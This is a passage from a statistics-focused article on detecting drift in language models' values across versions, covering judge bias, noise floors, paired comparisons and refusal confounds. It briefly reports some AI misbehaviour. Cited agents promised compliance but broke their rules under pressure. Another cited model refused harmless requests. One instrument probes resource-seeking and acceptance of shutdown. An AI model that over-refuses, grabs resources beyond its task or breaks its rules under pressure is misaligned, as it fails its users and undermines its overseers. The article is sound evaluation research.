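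Anchor texts are a fixed set of saved answers, perhaps two hundred, that researchers rescore whenever anything about the scoring changes, to see whether the change shifts the scores. Suppose an old version of the model averaged 3.4 for caution on a 0-to-6 scale. The provider then retires the judge, and its replacement gives the new version an average of 3.9. If the anchor texts averaged 3.2 under the old judge and 3.6 under the replacement, 0.4 of the 0.5-point rise probably comes from the change of judge.

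Subtracting 0.4 is only a rough correction, because the new judge may be more generous to some kinds of answer than to others. Rescoring every old answer with the new judge is better. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) advises keeping every reply partly for this reason. The anchors are still useful for deciding whether older published scores can go on the same graph as new ones. They should cover the whole scale and include refusals and awkward cases like the care-home answer. They should also include answers from the newest version, since old answers can't show how a judge treats a new style.

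Rescoring the anchors also helps catch unannounced changes in a judge. Kaplan's judge gave the same label 98.5 percent of the time when it scored 600 replies twice. If a judge that consistent matches only 90 percent of its labels from a month earlier, it has probably changed.

When the retirement of a scoring model is planned, researchers have time to prepare. For example, Rakshit and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to label stances. Until OpenAI shuts that model down, anyone who wants to extend their results can score the same answers with both GPT-4.1 and its replacement.

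### When a judge's errors cancel

Kaplan argues that a judge doesn't have to be very accurate to detect drift, because errors that are the same before and after a change cancel out. When scores on a scale are averaged, for example, a judge that rates every answer half a point too high raises both averages by half a point, so the difference between them stays the same.

With yes-or-no labels it is not quite true. Let p be the share of answers that really are cautious, h the share of those that the judge catches, and f the share of the other answers that it wrongly labels cautious. Then

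measured rate = h × p + f × (1 − p)

and if h and f are the same for both versions,

measured difference = (h − f) × (true difference)

Constant errors therefore shrink the measured difference. When Kaplan tested the judge on medical advice of known quality, it flagged 77 percent of the harmful answers and none of the correct ones. With those error rates, a true rise of 10 points in harmful advice would be measured as a rise of 7.7 points.

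The result can be much worse if the judge's errors differ between versions. In every row of the table below, the judge catches 80 percent of the cautious answers, but in two rows it wrongly flags more of the new version's answers than of the old version's, perhaps because the new ones contain more lists of considerations.

| False alarms, old and new version | True share of cautious answers | Measured share |
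|---|---|---|
| 10% and 10% | 30% → 50% | 31% → 45% |
| 10% and 20% | 30% → 30% | 31% → 38% |
| 10% and 25% | 30% → 20% | 31% → 36% |

In the last row the model has become less cautious, and the judge reports that it has become more so.

Kou and colleagues found a real reversal of this kind. They used a judge to measure how often OLMo-3 revised its own reasoning, then checked it on 60 sentences that a panel of people had labeled without seeing its verdicts. Revisions rose from 1.3 to 15.9 percent of sentences during reinforcement learning according to the panel, but fell from 26.0 to 12.9 percent according to the judge. Almost all the revisions the judge reported in the base model must have been false alarms, at a rate of about 25 percent. In the final checkpoint, that rate can't have been higher than about 15 percent, because the judge reported revisions in only 12.9 percent of sentences.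 A second judge got the direction right. Sixty sentences are too few to estimate these rates precisely. Still, the first judge got the direction wrong despite having a kappa of 0.64 with the human labels, about the same as Rakshit and colleagues' judge, so fairly good overall agreement doesn't guarantee that a judge will get a trend right.

Kaplan's evidence that the judge's errors cancel is that two samples from the same unchanged model got nearly equal scores. Both samples had the same style, so the judge's errors on them had to be about equal. This result does not show that the errors cancel between two versions that write differently, because those errors may not be equal.

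A judge can also miss the kind of change that occurred, a limit Kaplan acknowledges. In a mild example from the study, a second judge rated replies from 1 to 7 and gave the top score to 97 percent of those from the comparison model, so its scores could hardly show an improvement. Harder questions would have left more room on the scale.

The best protection is to have people label a sample from each version, without knowing which is which, and to calculate h and f for each version separately. The measured rates can then be corrected:

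p = (measured rate − f) / (h − f)

For the new version in the last row, this gives (0.36 − 0.25) / (0.80 − 0.25) = 0.20, the true share. To reliably tell a false-alarm rate of 10 percent from one of 20 percent, researchers need about 200 answers per version that people have labeled as not cautious. A check that takes less work is to rewrite some of the old version's answers in the new version's style, keeping the advice the same, and see whether the scores change.

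### Judges and their own families

Familiar style may be one reason that judges often favor answers from related models. Such favoritism is hard to measure because the related models' answers may actually be better. Awuni and colleagues therefore compared how the same answers did with a judge from their own family and with the other judges. They collected 9,312 judgments from Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi models, and no judge rated its own answers. All four families did better with their own judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. The more obvious method, which compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, made Qwen look highly biased and Yi unbiased, mainly because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst.

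Each judge also predicted its own family's text better, giving it about twice the probability per token. Accounting for this removed 61 percent of the measured preference. This doesn't prove that predictability causes the favoritism, but a new version that writes less like the judge than the old one did may lose points for its style.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that every judge model ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and that hiding the models' names reduced this bias by only about 8 percent.

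The direction of the bias is less consistent in other studies. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to their own families but that Llama and Mistral judges did not. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges scored their own families slightly higher, while a Qwen judge scored its own family lower. Researchers therefore have to test the judge they are using rather than apply a standard correction.

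These studies asked judges to rate the quality of answers. A question like "Does this answer encourage tradition?" probably leaves less room for favoritism, though still some. If both versions come from the judge's model family, some of the bias should also cancel out when they are compared. The bias is less likely to cancel out if the judge is one of the versions being compared, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 was in Anthropic's study of three Claude models.

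A panel of judges from different companies helps if their biases differ. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, had five models score moral dilemmas and took the median. The models' agreement was about 0.63 on Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that works for more than two raters. But judges can agree because they share a mistake. Contreras compared models' self-reports with other ratings of how responsive and engaged their answers were. The self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the ratings of a three-judge panel but at only 0.18 with people's ratings of the same models. Measuring agreement among the judges could not have revealed this difference, though with 25 models the evidence is only suggestive.

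### Checking scores against people

Human labels are the usual standard for checking a model's scores, but they contain mistakes too. Chen and colleagues describe an argument for banning homeschooling because it deprives children of life skills and contact with their peers. The annotators labeled it an appeal to tradition and the model did not, but the annotators' label is hard to justify. Researchers should have at least two people label each text and report how often they agree, since a model judge can hardly match the labels more often than people match each other.

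In *Values in the Wild*, reviewers looked at labels that Claude had already attached. Reviewers working this way catch labels that don't belong, but they can easily overlook values the judge missed. To find those, people have to label the texts from scratch.

Averages are usually more trustworthy than single labels. Contreras's 151 raters often disagreed about individual answers, but across the 25 models, their average ratings had a mean correlation of 0.51 with the judges' average ratings. A second scoring method can support the judge's scores if it doesn't share the judge's weaknesses. For example, if a judge rates a new version as more cautious, researchers could count how many of its answers recommend seeing a professional.

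### Stated values and choices

A scale can be stable, unbiased and in agreement with human readers and still fail to predict what a model will do. Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, compared the values that models state with the actions they choose. They combined 12 countries with 11 topics, such as health and religion, to get 132 scenarios, and paired each with 56 of Schwartz's values. For every pair, a language model described two actions in the first person, one that fits the value and one that goes against it, which produced 14,784 descriptions. In separate tasks, seven models then stated how far they agreed with the value in that scenario and chose between the two actions.

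To summarize how well the answers matched, Shen and colleagues used the F1 score. Here it counts the cases in which a model rejected the value in both tasks (B) and those in which it rejected it in only one (M):

F1 = 2B / (2B + M)

The average F1 scores ranged from 0.18 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini; random answers would score about 0.3. These scores understate how often a model's answers matched, because this F1 ignores all the cases in which a model accepted the value both times, and models accepted most values. Only 14 to 19 percent of each model's 7,392 pairs of answers differed. If a model accepted values three-quarters of the time in each task and its answers were unrelated, about 38 percent of the pairs would differ. Stated values therefore predict choices to some extent, though there is a real gap between them.

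The mismatches also went in different directions. In nearly all of GPT-3.5-turbo's, the model rejected a value and then chose the action that fit it, while Claude Sonnet 4 mostly endorsed a value and then chose the action against it. Some of this may come from the descriptions. In one example, a model endorsed loyalty in a religious setting but chose to criticize fellow members publicly when it disagreed with them, which many loyal people would also do.

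Choosing between two descriptions is also still a kind of questionnaire, a criticism that *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) makes of research in the area generally. Rakshit, Shen and colleagues moved closer to ordinary use by having models write advice for 4,941 dilemmas, after first asking each model which of the ten Schwartz values the advice should encourage or discourage. GPT-4o's advice matched its answers with an F1 of 0.45, averaged over the three possible labels, compared with about 0.30 for random labels. The score fell to 0.42 when GPT-4o reasoned in writing first. Two of the three other models also did worse with reasoning, while Gemini 3 Flash did slightly better.

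Part of that gap comes from the measurement. The judge's mistakes lower the match even when the advice fits the stated values perfectly. A short reply can't express ten values, and the scoring treats any value the reply doesn't mention as neutral. If GPT-4o endorsed benevolence and then gave practical advice about a lease, that would count as a mismatch.

Other studies, using different methods, have found weak links between how models describe themselves and how they answer other questions. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a standard values questionnaire and 15,000 multiple-choice questions based on dilemmas from Reddit. The two sets of results correlated at 0.32, compared with 0.41 for the 47 people who took a shorter version. The models differed somewhat on the questionnaire but made nearly identical choices in the dilemmas, with correlations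 between models of 0.99 or higher. A questionnaire could therefore show drift between two versions that make almost the same choices. In Contreras's study, the average correlation between models' descriptions of themselves and people's ratings of their answers was only 0.09.

How to validate a score depends on the claim it supports. If the claim is that a new version gives more cautious advice, an accurate score of the advice is enough, because the advice is the behavior being measured. If the claim is about an agent that sends emails or spends money, researchers need records of what it did. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) tested agents whose underlying model had been swapped for another. When asked beforehand, the agents promised strong compliance with their rules in every run, but under pressure they broke the rules in 2.9 to 6.2 percent of runs, depending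 on the model. Scoring only the promises would have shown no difference between the models.

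## Separating a real difference from noise

An unchanged model rarely gets the same average score twice. According to the paper that introduces *evalci* (2026), a statistics program for model evaluations, two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models. Interpreting a difference between versions as drift therefore requires knowing the noise floor, which is how much an unchanged model's score differs between repeated measurements. The noise floor depends on the model and the kind of question, so a figure from another study is only a rough guide.

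### Asking the same question again

Du, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models*, asked four small open models each question ten times in identical words. Some questions came from a 40-item values questionnaire, in which the model rates how much it resembles a briefly described person. Others were dilemmas with two possible actions. The models also wrote freely about each questionnaire item ten times. The table gives the share of items on which the ten answers were not all the same.

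| Model | Questionnaire ratings | Actions in dilemmas | Stances in free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B | 100% | 0% | 42.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.5% | 29.3% | 77% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0.4% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.5% | 27% | 62% |

A noise floor measured with multiple-choice questions can't be used to estimate the noise in essays or advice. Mistral-7B gave the same rating all ten times on every item, but its stance in free text changed on nine out of ten items. GLM4-9B never changed its action in a dilemma but changed its rating on every questionnaire item.

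These percentages also make a model look less consistent than it is. A model that gives its usual answer to each question 90 percent of the time has only a 35 percent chance of giving it ten times in a row (0.9¹⁰), so about 65 percent of questions would count as changed, even though the model's average over many questions could be quite steady.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove this variation, because it changes what the test measures. Suppose the old version supports a policy in 55 percent of its one-word answers and the new version in 45 percent. At a temperature of zero, each version always gives its most likely answer, so support would appear to drop from 100 percent to zero. A real drop from 95 to 55 percent would not show up at all. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) points out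 that the most likely answer may not be typical when answers are long, because the probability is spread over many similar texts.

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee identical answers. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026), the same model ran at zero temperature on two machines, and its outputs diverged after a few hundred tokens because the machines summed numbers in a different order.

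### Wording and the order of the options

Repeating a prompt with the same wording doesn't measure how much the wording affects the answers. Mistral-7B was steady in the first column of the table, but it kept only about a fifth of its questionnaire answers after minor changes to the prompts. When Du and colleagues swapped the order of the two options in the dilemmas, Llama-3-8B kept 44.6 percent of its choices of action, while random choices would have matched about 50 percent of the time. The model tended to pick whichever option came second.

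*Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) argues that such answers are hard to interpret as a model's values, since a change that leaves the meaning of the question intact should not change the answer much. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tried to put a number on the problem. They asked twelve models ten questions from an international values survey, using 30 versions of the system prompt that varied in tone (neutral, friendly or combative) and in how they described the respondent. For each model and question they then calculated

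noise-to-signal ratio = (spread over repeats + spread over wordings) / spread between models

where each spread is a standard deviation. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases, or 42 percent, which means that the noise was larger than the typical difference between models. Tone alone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on a map of cultural values, about as far as some countries are from each other. It moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.11.

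The 42 percent is probably too high, because Nguyen and Ahmad add the two standard deviations, a choice they describe as conservative. Independent sources of noise combine as the root of the sum of squares, so standard deviations of 3 and 4 combine to 5, not 7. The ratio also describes asking a question once, while a careful study would average over different wordings. But the study could barely measure sampling noise for the commercial models, so the ratios for those models are too low.

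Refusals need separate treatment. Llama 3.1 8B declined the questions about abortion and homosexuality in all 30 wordings. A program that codes this as zero variation would make these refusals look like the model's most reliable answers. Nguyen and Ahmad left these cases out of the ratio and reported them separately.

Models' choices seem to be less sensitive to wording than their ratings. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang and colleagues found that rewording moderately affected the values models reported on a questionnaire but hardly affected their choices in dilemmas. Rakshit and colleagues found that rewording mostly changed how strongly a model endorsed a value, and seldom whether it was for or against it. Wording is therefore probably less of a problem when tracking stances than when tracking scores from 1 to 6.

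Comparing two versions also has an advantage over mapping twelve models. If both versions answer all 30 wordings, any effect a wording has on both cancels when we subtract one score from the other. Only wordings that affect the versions differently add noise to the measured drift.

### What came earlier in the conversation

Most tests put each question in a fresh conversation, but users often ask for advice after talking about something else. In *Stick to your Role!*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) gave 21 models, all now old, a values questionnaire after a short chat about grammar, chess, history, a poem or a joke. For each model, they ranked the ten Schwartz values by score after each topic and correlated the rankings across topics. The average correlation was 0.84 for Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, the most stable model, 0.47 for Llama-2-70b-chat, and 0.17 for its base version.

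For comparison, Kovač and colleagues cite a study of people aged 20 at the start, whose own value rankings correlated at 0.59 over eight years. They warn that this comparison favors the models, because eight years of adult life ought to change a person more than a conversation about chess changes a model.

Longer chats made no difference to these correlations, but they did matter when Mixtral played fictional characters. Kovač and colleagues ranked the characters on each value and checked whether the order stayed the same across topics. The correlation fell from 0.42 after 3 messages to 0.15 after 43, as the characters drifted toward similar values. A test that asks a model to play a role, or that uses long simulated conversations, therefore needs its own noise floor.

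### The day of testing

*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) measured how much chatbots' answers vary over a month. Twice a day from September 13 to October 12, 2026, each of five chatbot configurations scored 40 actions of recent US presidents from −5 to +5 for their long-term effect on the country. Each run used a new chat in the ordinary consumer interface.

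| Comparison | Average difference per action | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Same chatbot, same day | 0.27 to 0.39 | Mistral, 0.55 |
| Same chatbot, 25 days apart | 0.46 to 0.62 | Mistral, about 1.0 |
| Different chatbots, same day | 0.67 to 0.88 | Claude Opus 5 at two effort settings, 0.38 |

Scores usually differed less after 25 days than they did between chatbots. The average absolute difference after 25 days was 0.46 to 0.62, but very little of that comes from the passing of time. An average of absolute differences is above zero even for two samples from an unchanged model, and same-day repeats already account for more than half of the 25-day figure. Another 0.08 to 0.20 appeared from one day to the next. Vasilyev shuffled the list of actions daily and attributes most of this increase to the new order, though the design can't fully separate the effect of the order from that of the day.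 Excluding Mistral, the remaining 24 days added only 0.06 to 0.14.

Sudden changes were a bigger problem than gradual ones. Mistral moved the account to a new interface mid-month, and from that day its scores were milder and its confidence was about a point lower. On six days, Claude Sonnet 5 gave a later training cutoff date, wrote longer comments, and rated a separate list of hypothetical reforms as less contested. On five days in the week before Anthropic released Opus 5.5, both settings of Opus 5 gave markedly more neutral answers. At maximum effort, 14.3 percent of its scores on those days were zero, compared with 2.5 percent on the other days before the release. Vasilyev picked out those five days after seeing the data, which exaggerates the contrast, but most of the measures still differ significantly between all nine days before the release and all the days after it.

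A researcher who questioned Opus 5 only on September 18 would have compared every later model with answers from an unusual day. Spreading the questions over several days and alternating between the old and new versions makes an unrepresentative baseline much less likely.

### How much noise the judge adds

Two recent estimates of how much of the noise comes from the judge appear to conflict. In Kaplan's study of drift, the judge accounts for 2 to 16 percent of the variability in a comparison. In Messing (2026), *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, the choice of judge accounts for 43.8 percent of the variance in a safety benchmark's average score. Disagreements between judges over particular answers add another 16.7 percent, and the wording of the prompt alone contributes less than 0.5 percent.

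Kaplan had one judge score the same replies twice, which measures how consistent that judge is. Messing had three judges score the same 141 answers, which measures how much judges differ from one another. The first measurement can't replace the second, because a perfectly consistent judge can still be stricter than every other judge.

Part of Messing's 43.8 percent doesn't affect measurements of drift, because a judge's strictness cancels out when it is equally strict with both versions. Messing's analysis doesn't estimate how often a judge is stricter than other judges with only one version. The cheapest check is whether a second judge, from another company, finds a similar difference when it scores both versions.

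Asking more questions won't reduce this kind of error. Messing simulated studies that used one judge and one prompt to score matches between chatbots. With 2,000 matches, the 95 percent intervals contained the average result across all judges and prompts only 78 percent of the time. Coverage fell further with larger samples, because the intervals kept narrowing around the result from one judge.

### Testing a model against itself

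Kaplan measures the noise floor directly, in the same study that looks for drift. The instrument has 30 questions about self-interest, such as whether the model would take on more resources or access than its task needs, and 30 about whether it would accept being stopped or modified. Another language model rewrote each question in six ways, giving 180 prompts per topic. There are also 35 harmful requests, which were not paraphrased. The judge sorts the replies into categories, and the score is the percentage that fall in the category counted as aligned. Kaplan used the instrument on two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and on fine-tuned copies of them. Some of the copies were trained on known amounts of harmful advice to confirm that the instrument detects a real change.

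Every model answers every prompt twice. The null test treats the two sets of answers as if they came from different versions and computes the drift between them. Both sets come from the same model, so the true difference is zero, even if the judge is biased. Across 40 models and settings, the two self-interest scores typically differed by about 3 points. The 95 percent interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, which matches the 5 percent rate of false alarms expected by chance. The other two question sets gave 1 and 0 false alarms.

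A null test measures only the noise from conditions that vary during the test. Kaplan's unmodified Qwen gave scores up to about 3 points apart when run on different servers at different times, a difference that two samples from one session could not have shown. One such gap shrank from 2.8 points to 0.3 after Kaplan excluded replies that took no position, so the servers may not explain the whole difference. Anyone testing the old version in May and the new one in June should therefore also run the null test across a month.

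Kaplan then separates the noise by source. Scoring the same replies twice measures the noise from the judge. Subtracting this from the variation in the null test gives the noise from the model's own randomness, which was 73 to 96 percent of the total. The remaining variation reflects real differences between the two models that vary from question to question.

This split of the variance shows where to spend money. If the judge causes 16 percent of the variance, the highest share in the study, a judge with no randomness would cut the standard error by only 8 percent. Using about 19 percent more questions would cut it by the same amount.

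The next step is to work out the smallest drift that the test would detect 80 percent of the time:

minimum detectable drift = 2.8 × standard error

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, the threshold for significance at the 5 percent level, and 0.84, the extra margin needed for 80 percent of samples to reach that threshold. For Qwen with reasoning on, the minimum detectable difference for self-interest was about 3 points. For Qwen with reasoning off and for Llama, it was 6.5 to 11 points, and for the harmful requests it was 11 to 23. Halving any of these minimums takes four times as many questions.

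Qwen with reasoning on is easier to measure because about 95 percent of its answers are aligned. The variance of a yes-or-no answer is p(1 − p), where p is the share of aligned answers. That is 0.05 at 95 percent and 0.23 at Llama's 63 percent.

When a test finds no significant drift, Kaplan reports how large a drift the test could have missed. This bound is the smallest range centered on zero that contains the whole 90 percent interval. For example, neither Qwen's nor Llama's self-interest score changed significantly after fine-tuning on correct medical advice. For Qwen with reasoning on, the 90 percent interval ran from −1.4 to +3.7 points, so any change is probably smaller than 3.7 points. For Llama, it ran from −8.6 to +4.2, so a drop of 8 points is still possible.

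A bound is most convincing when the researcher decides beforehand how large a change must be to matter. Kaplan compared the bounds with ±5 points but didn't choose that figure before the measurements. In an earlier study of output quality, Kaplan did set the limit in advance, at 0.3 points on a 7-point scale.

### Comparing the versions question by question

Suppose two versions answer the same questions and we compare their average scores. If we treat the averages as unrelated, the standard error of the difference is

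SE = √(SE_old² + SE_new²)

This wastes information, because some questions draw cautious answers from both versions and others from neither. Pairing removes that shared variation. For each question, subtract the old version's score from the new version's, and then use only the differences:

SE = standard deviation of the differences / √(number of questions)

If the two versions' scores vary equally and correlate at r across the questions, pairing the scores by question multiplies the variance of the estimated difference by 1 − r. At a correlation of 0.8, which is plausible for two versions of one model, pairing reduces the variance as much as using five times as many questions would, without requiring more data.

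Repeating each question also helps separate a real difference from noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes noise due to variation in a model's answers from noise due to the choice of questions. On a coding test of 164 questions where models get about half right, two models have to differ by about 11 percentage points for the gap to be significant without pairing. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing plus averaging over many answers to each question reduces it to between 2 and 4.

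For the same number of answers, adding new questions usually reduces noise more than repeating old ones. In one of Miller's examples, asking every question twice cuts the variance of a model's score by a third, while asking twice as many questions once each cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut the variance in that example by more than two-thirds. Repeats make more sense when good questions are scarce, or when pairing has already removed most of the variation between questions.

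A model that is cautious about one question on retirement savings will probably be cautious about five paraphrases of it, so the six answers carry much less information than answers to six different questions. Treating the answers as independent makes the standard error too small. Miller found that ignoring similar overlap between questions made the standard error for one reading test about three times too small, because many of its questions were about the same passages. In Kaplan's data, the similarity of the paraphrases multiplied the variance by up to three.

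Kaplan addresses this by resampling whole questions. The program draws 30 questions at random from the original 30, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all six paraphrases of each question it draws and computes the drift for the new set. It does this 10,000 times, and the middle 95 percent of the results form the interval. If the paraphrases of each question give nearly the same result, the interval is about as wide as it would be with one paraphrase per question.

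### A worked example

Two versions answer the same 200 questions, and a judge scores each answer for caution on a scale from 0 to 100. The new version scores 3 points higher on average. The differences on individual questions have a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard error is therefore

20 / √200 = 1.41

and the 95 percent interval is 3 ± 1.96 × 1.41, or 0.2 to 5.8 points. Zero is just outside it, so there is fairly good evidence that the new version is more cautious, but the increase could be trivial or nearly 6 points.

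Suppose the researchers had asked each question in six almost identical wordings, and the wordings made no difference to the scores. They would have 1,200 pairs of answers, and a program that wrongly treated those pairs as independent would calculate a standard error of 20 / √1,200 = 0.58.

| Calculation | Standard error | 95% interval | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 questions | 1.41 | 0.2 to 5.8 | 0.7 to 5.3 |
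| 1,200 wordings treated as independent | 0.58 | 1.9 to 4.1 | 2.1 to 3.9 |

In the correct analysis, a difference this large would arise by chance about once in 30 tries if nothing had changed, whereas the careless analysis puts the chance at once in 5 million. Suppose the developer had also decided that a shift of less than 5 points was harmless. The careless 90 percent interval falls entirely below that limit, but the correct one reaches 5.3. The data therefore support the conclusion that the new version is more cautious, but not that the shift is small enough to be harmless.

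If the average difference stayed at 3 points, a developer would need 271 questions to bring the upper end of the 90 percent interval below 5. The developer would need about 620 to have an 80 percent chance of that result, assuming the true shift is 3 points.

The minimum detectable drift here is 2.8 × 1.41, or about 4 points. If the true shift is exactly 3 points, a second study with 200 new questions would find a significant result only about 56 percent of the time, so a failure to replicate would be weak evidence against the first result.

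The interval also assumes that only the version changed. If the two versions ran on different servers whose results differed by 3 points, as Kaplan's sometimes did, the server difference alone could produce the whole effect.

### Testing many values at once

Few people would run such a study for caution alone. If they test 20 values, none of them has changed and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5 percent level is

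1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests, so each of 20 values would need p < 0.0025. The shift in caution, with a p-value of 0.034, would be significant if caution were the only value in the study, but not if it were one of 20 and the researchers had no prior reason to single it out.

Bonferroni's correction limits the chance of even one false alarm, but it misses many real changes. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings. With 20 tests, it sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with 0.05 × k / 20. If the three smallest are 0.001, 0.004 and 0.006, the limits are 0.0025, 0.005 and 0.0075, so all three pass. Only the first would pass Bonferroni's limit of 0.0025. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a search for changes worth a closer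 look, while Bonferroni is better for supporting a public claim that a particular value has changed.

The values a model expresses are not independent, since a warm answer is often encouraging too. The null test doesn't assume independence. It applies the entire analysis, with all 20 values, to two samples from the old version. If the analysis finds changes in four values there, four changes between the old and new versions aren't worth reporting, because noise alone can produce that many.

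The largest of many measured differences tends to be an overestimate, because chance helped make it the largest. Kaplan chose self-interest for the main study after a preliminary run over seven traits, in which self-interest fell by about 18 points after harmful fine-tuning. With newly written questions, it fell by 12 points.

Comparing several new versions with the same old version can also mislead. If the old version's sampled answers happen to be unusually bold, all the new versions will look more cautious, and their agreement will seem to confirm a real change. In a pilot for the output-quality study, Kaplan found that half the variance in the models' scores was shared because of the common baseline. Sampling the baseline model twice and averaging the results lowered the correlation between the models' scores from 0.49 to 0.12.

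*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) shows how to fit one statistical model to any number of language models, treating related questions as groups. The paper tests the method on six models and 1,497 questions, and concludes that claims that one model ranks above another hold up only after both pairing and a correction for multiple comparisons.

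### Why three or four versions can't establish a trend

A caution score can rise steadily across four versions of a model by chance, even if the developer's models aren't becoming more cautious. Four scores can fall in 24 different orders, and two of those, steadily up and steadily down, look like a trend. If the order were random, one of these two would appear about 8 percent of the time. With three versions, a steady rise or fall would appear a third of the time.

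Developers often build a new version of a model from the last one, so its score on a value such as caution starts from the previous version's score. If each update is equally likely to raise or lower that score, three updates in a row will move it in the same direction 25 percent of the time. Someone who tracks 20 unrelated values over four versions should therefore expect about five of them to rise or fall steadily by chance.

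Asking each version more questions doesn't establish a trend across versions. With 100,000 questions per version, we could be nearly certain that caution rose in each of the three successive updates, and it would be fair to report that. But calling the increases a trend implies that something keeps pushing the models in one direction and will probably push the next one the same way. The sample for that claim is only three updates.

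## Ruling out other explanations

A score can change by far more than the noise floor even if the new version weighs every consideration as the old one did. The new version may decline more questions, write longer answers or have seen the test during training. Changes in users' requests, system prompts or hosting can also affect the score, but researchers can mostly prevent those by controlling what they send and where they send it. The explanations below are harder to exclude because they come with the new version. Several are real changes that users would notice, but it is a mistake to report them as a shift in something else, such as politics or compassion.

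### Refusals

Hua and colleagues built their rankings from questions with sample answers for each score from 0 to 6. Sun, Conmy and Engels (2026), in *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, noticed that for some values the samples that earn a 6 are consistently refusals. The way to get full marks for "intellectual property rights," for example, is to turn the request down. They merged the values into 265 groups and gave each one a refusal score:

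refusal score = top-scored sample answers that are refusals / all top-scored sample answers

They then compared these refusal scores with the value rankings of twelve models. Values with high refusal scores tended to rank near the top for Claude models and near the bottom for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Much of a model's profile across the 265 values therefore reflects how readily it refuses.

Correcting a model's excessive refusals could easily produce false drift. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes refused fairly harmless requests, and that later Claude models did so much less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also ranks copyright protection very highly, according to Hua and colleagues. If a later model ranked copyright protection lower, along with dozens of other protective values, it might seem less principled when its developer had only corrected excessive refusals.

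If the values that rose or fell the most also have the highest refusal scores, the analyst has probably counted one change dozens of times.

Sun and colleagues rebuilt the test to remove the problem, using new questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not refuse and new sample answers that contained no refusals. Values that had high refusal scores in the original test still tended to move together in the new one, though less strongly. One reason may be that a model inclined to refuse risky requests also adds more warnings to its other answers. The new questions are also milder, so they can't show whether a version has changed its response to dangerous requests. Running both tests is better than choosing one. A shift that appears only in the original test is probably a shift in refusals.

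Refusals can also distort a simple percentage. Suppose version A answers 90 political questions, with 54 answers leaning left and 36 leaning right. Version B refuses 40 of them and answers the other 50 exactly as A did. B's percentage of left-leaning answers can still differ from A's 60%, depending on which questions it refused.

| | B leans left | B leans right | B declines | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
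| A leans left | 25 | 0 | 29 | 54 |
| A leans right | 0 | 25 | 11 | 36 |

The left-leaning share of answers falls from 60 percent in version A to 50 percent in version B, although no answer has switched sides. The share changes because B refuses some questions that A answered. Counting refusals as neutral doesn't solve the problem, because the left's lead over the right still falls from 20 percent of all questions to zero. The difference disappears when the versions are compared only on the 50 questions that both answered, since both split 25 to 25 on those.

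The refusals may still not be politically neutral. B declined 54 percent of the questions that A had answered from the left and 31 percent of those it had answered from the right, a gap that chance would produce only a few percent of the time. Perhaps B avoids a topic, such as abortion, on which A leaned left. It is accurate to report that B's stances haven't changed where it gives them, and that it declines to answer more often where A leaned left. If B had answered the 40 questions it declined, its left-leaning share could have been anywhere from 28 to 72 percent.

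Versions of a model can differ widely in how many questions they answer. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave two versions of GPT-4 the same opinion-survey questions. The March 2023 version answered 97.6 percent of them and the June version answered 22.1 percent, so their opinions can be compared on only about a fifth of the survey.

It also helps to record how a model refuses, because a judge can find values in an explanation but hardly any in "I can't help with that." A version that stops explaining its refusals will therefore seem to express fewer values, even if nothing else has changed. Models already differ in this way. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Claude usually explained its concerns and suggested alternatives, while OpenAI's o3 was the most likely to decline without elaborating.

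Answers can also be missing because the model reached its token limit. Kaplan let Qwen3.5-9B use up to 8,000 tokens for its reasoning and answer. The unmodified model almost never ran out, but a copy fine-tuned on correct medical advice ran out at least once on 30 percent of the prompts. Kaplan discarded those attempts and asked again. A later experiment gave weak evidence that the longest deliberations showed somewhat more drift, so discarding the unfinished attempts may have hidden some of it. Researchers should at least report the number of unfinished answers for each version.

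### Hedging and length

Hedged answers need their own category. Answers to Kaplan's self-interest questions can seek extra resources, decline them or hedge, and only declining counts as aligned. Suppose that out of 100 answers, an old version of a model gives 85 that decline, 5 that hedge and 10 that seek resources, while a new version gives 75, 15 and 10. The aligned score drops by 10 points because more answers are hedged, while the number that seek resources stays the same. Publishing all three counts lets readers see that the drop doesn't come from more resource-seeking.

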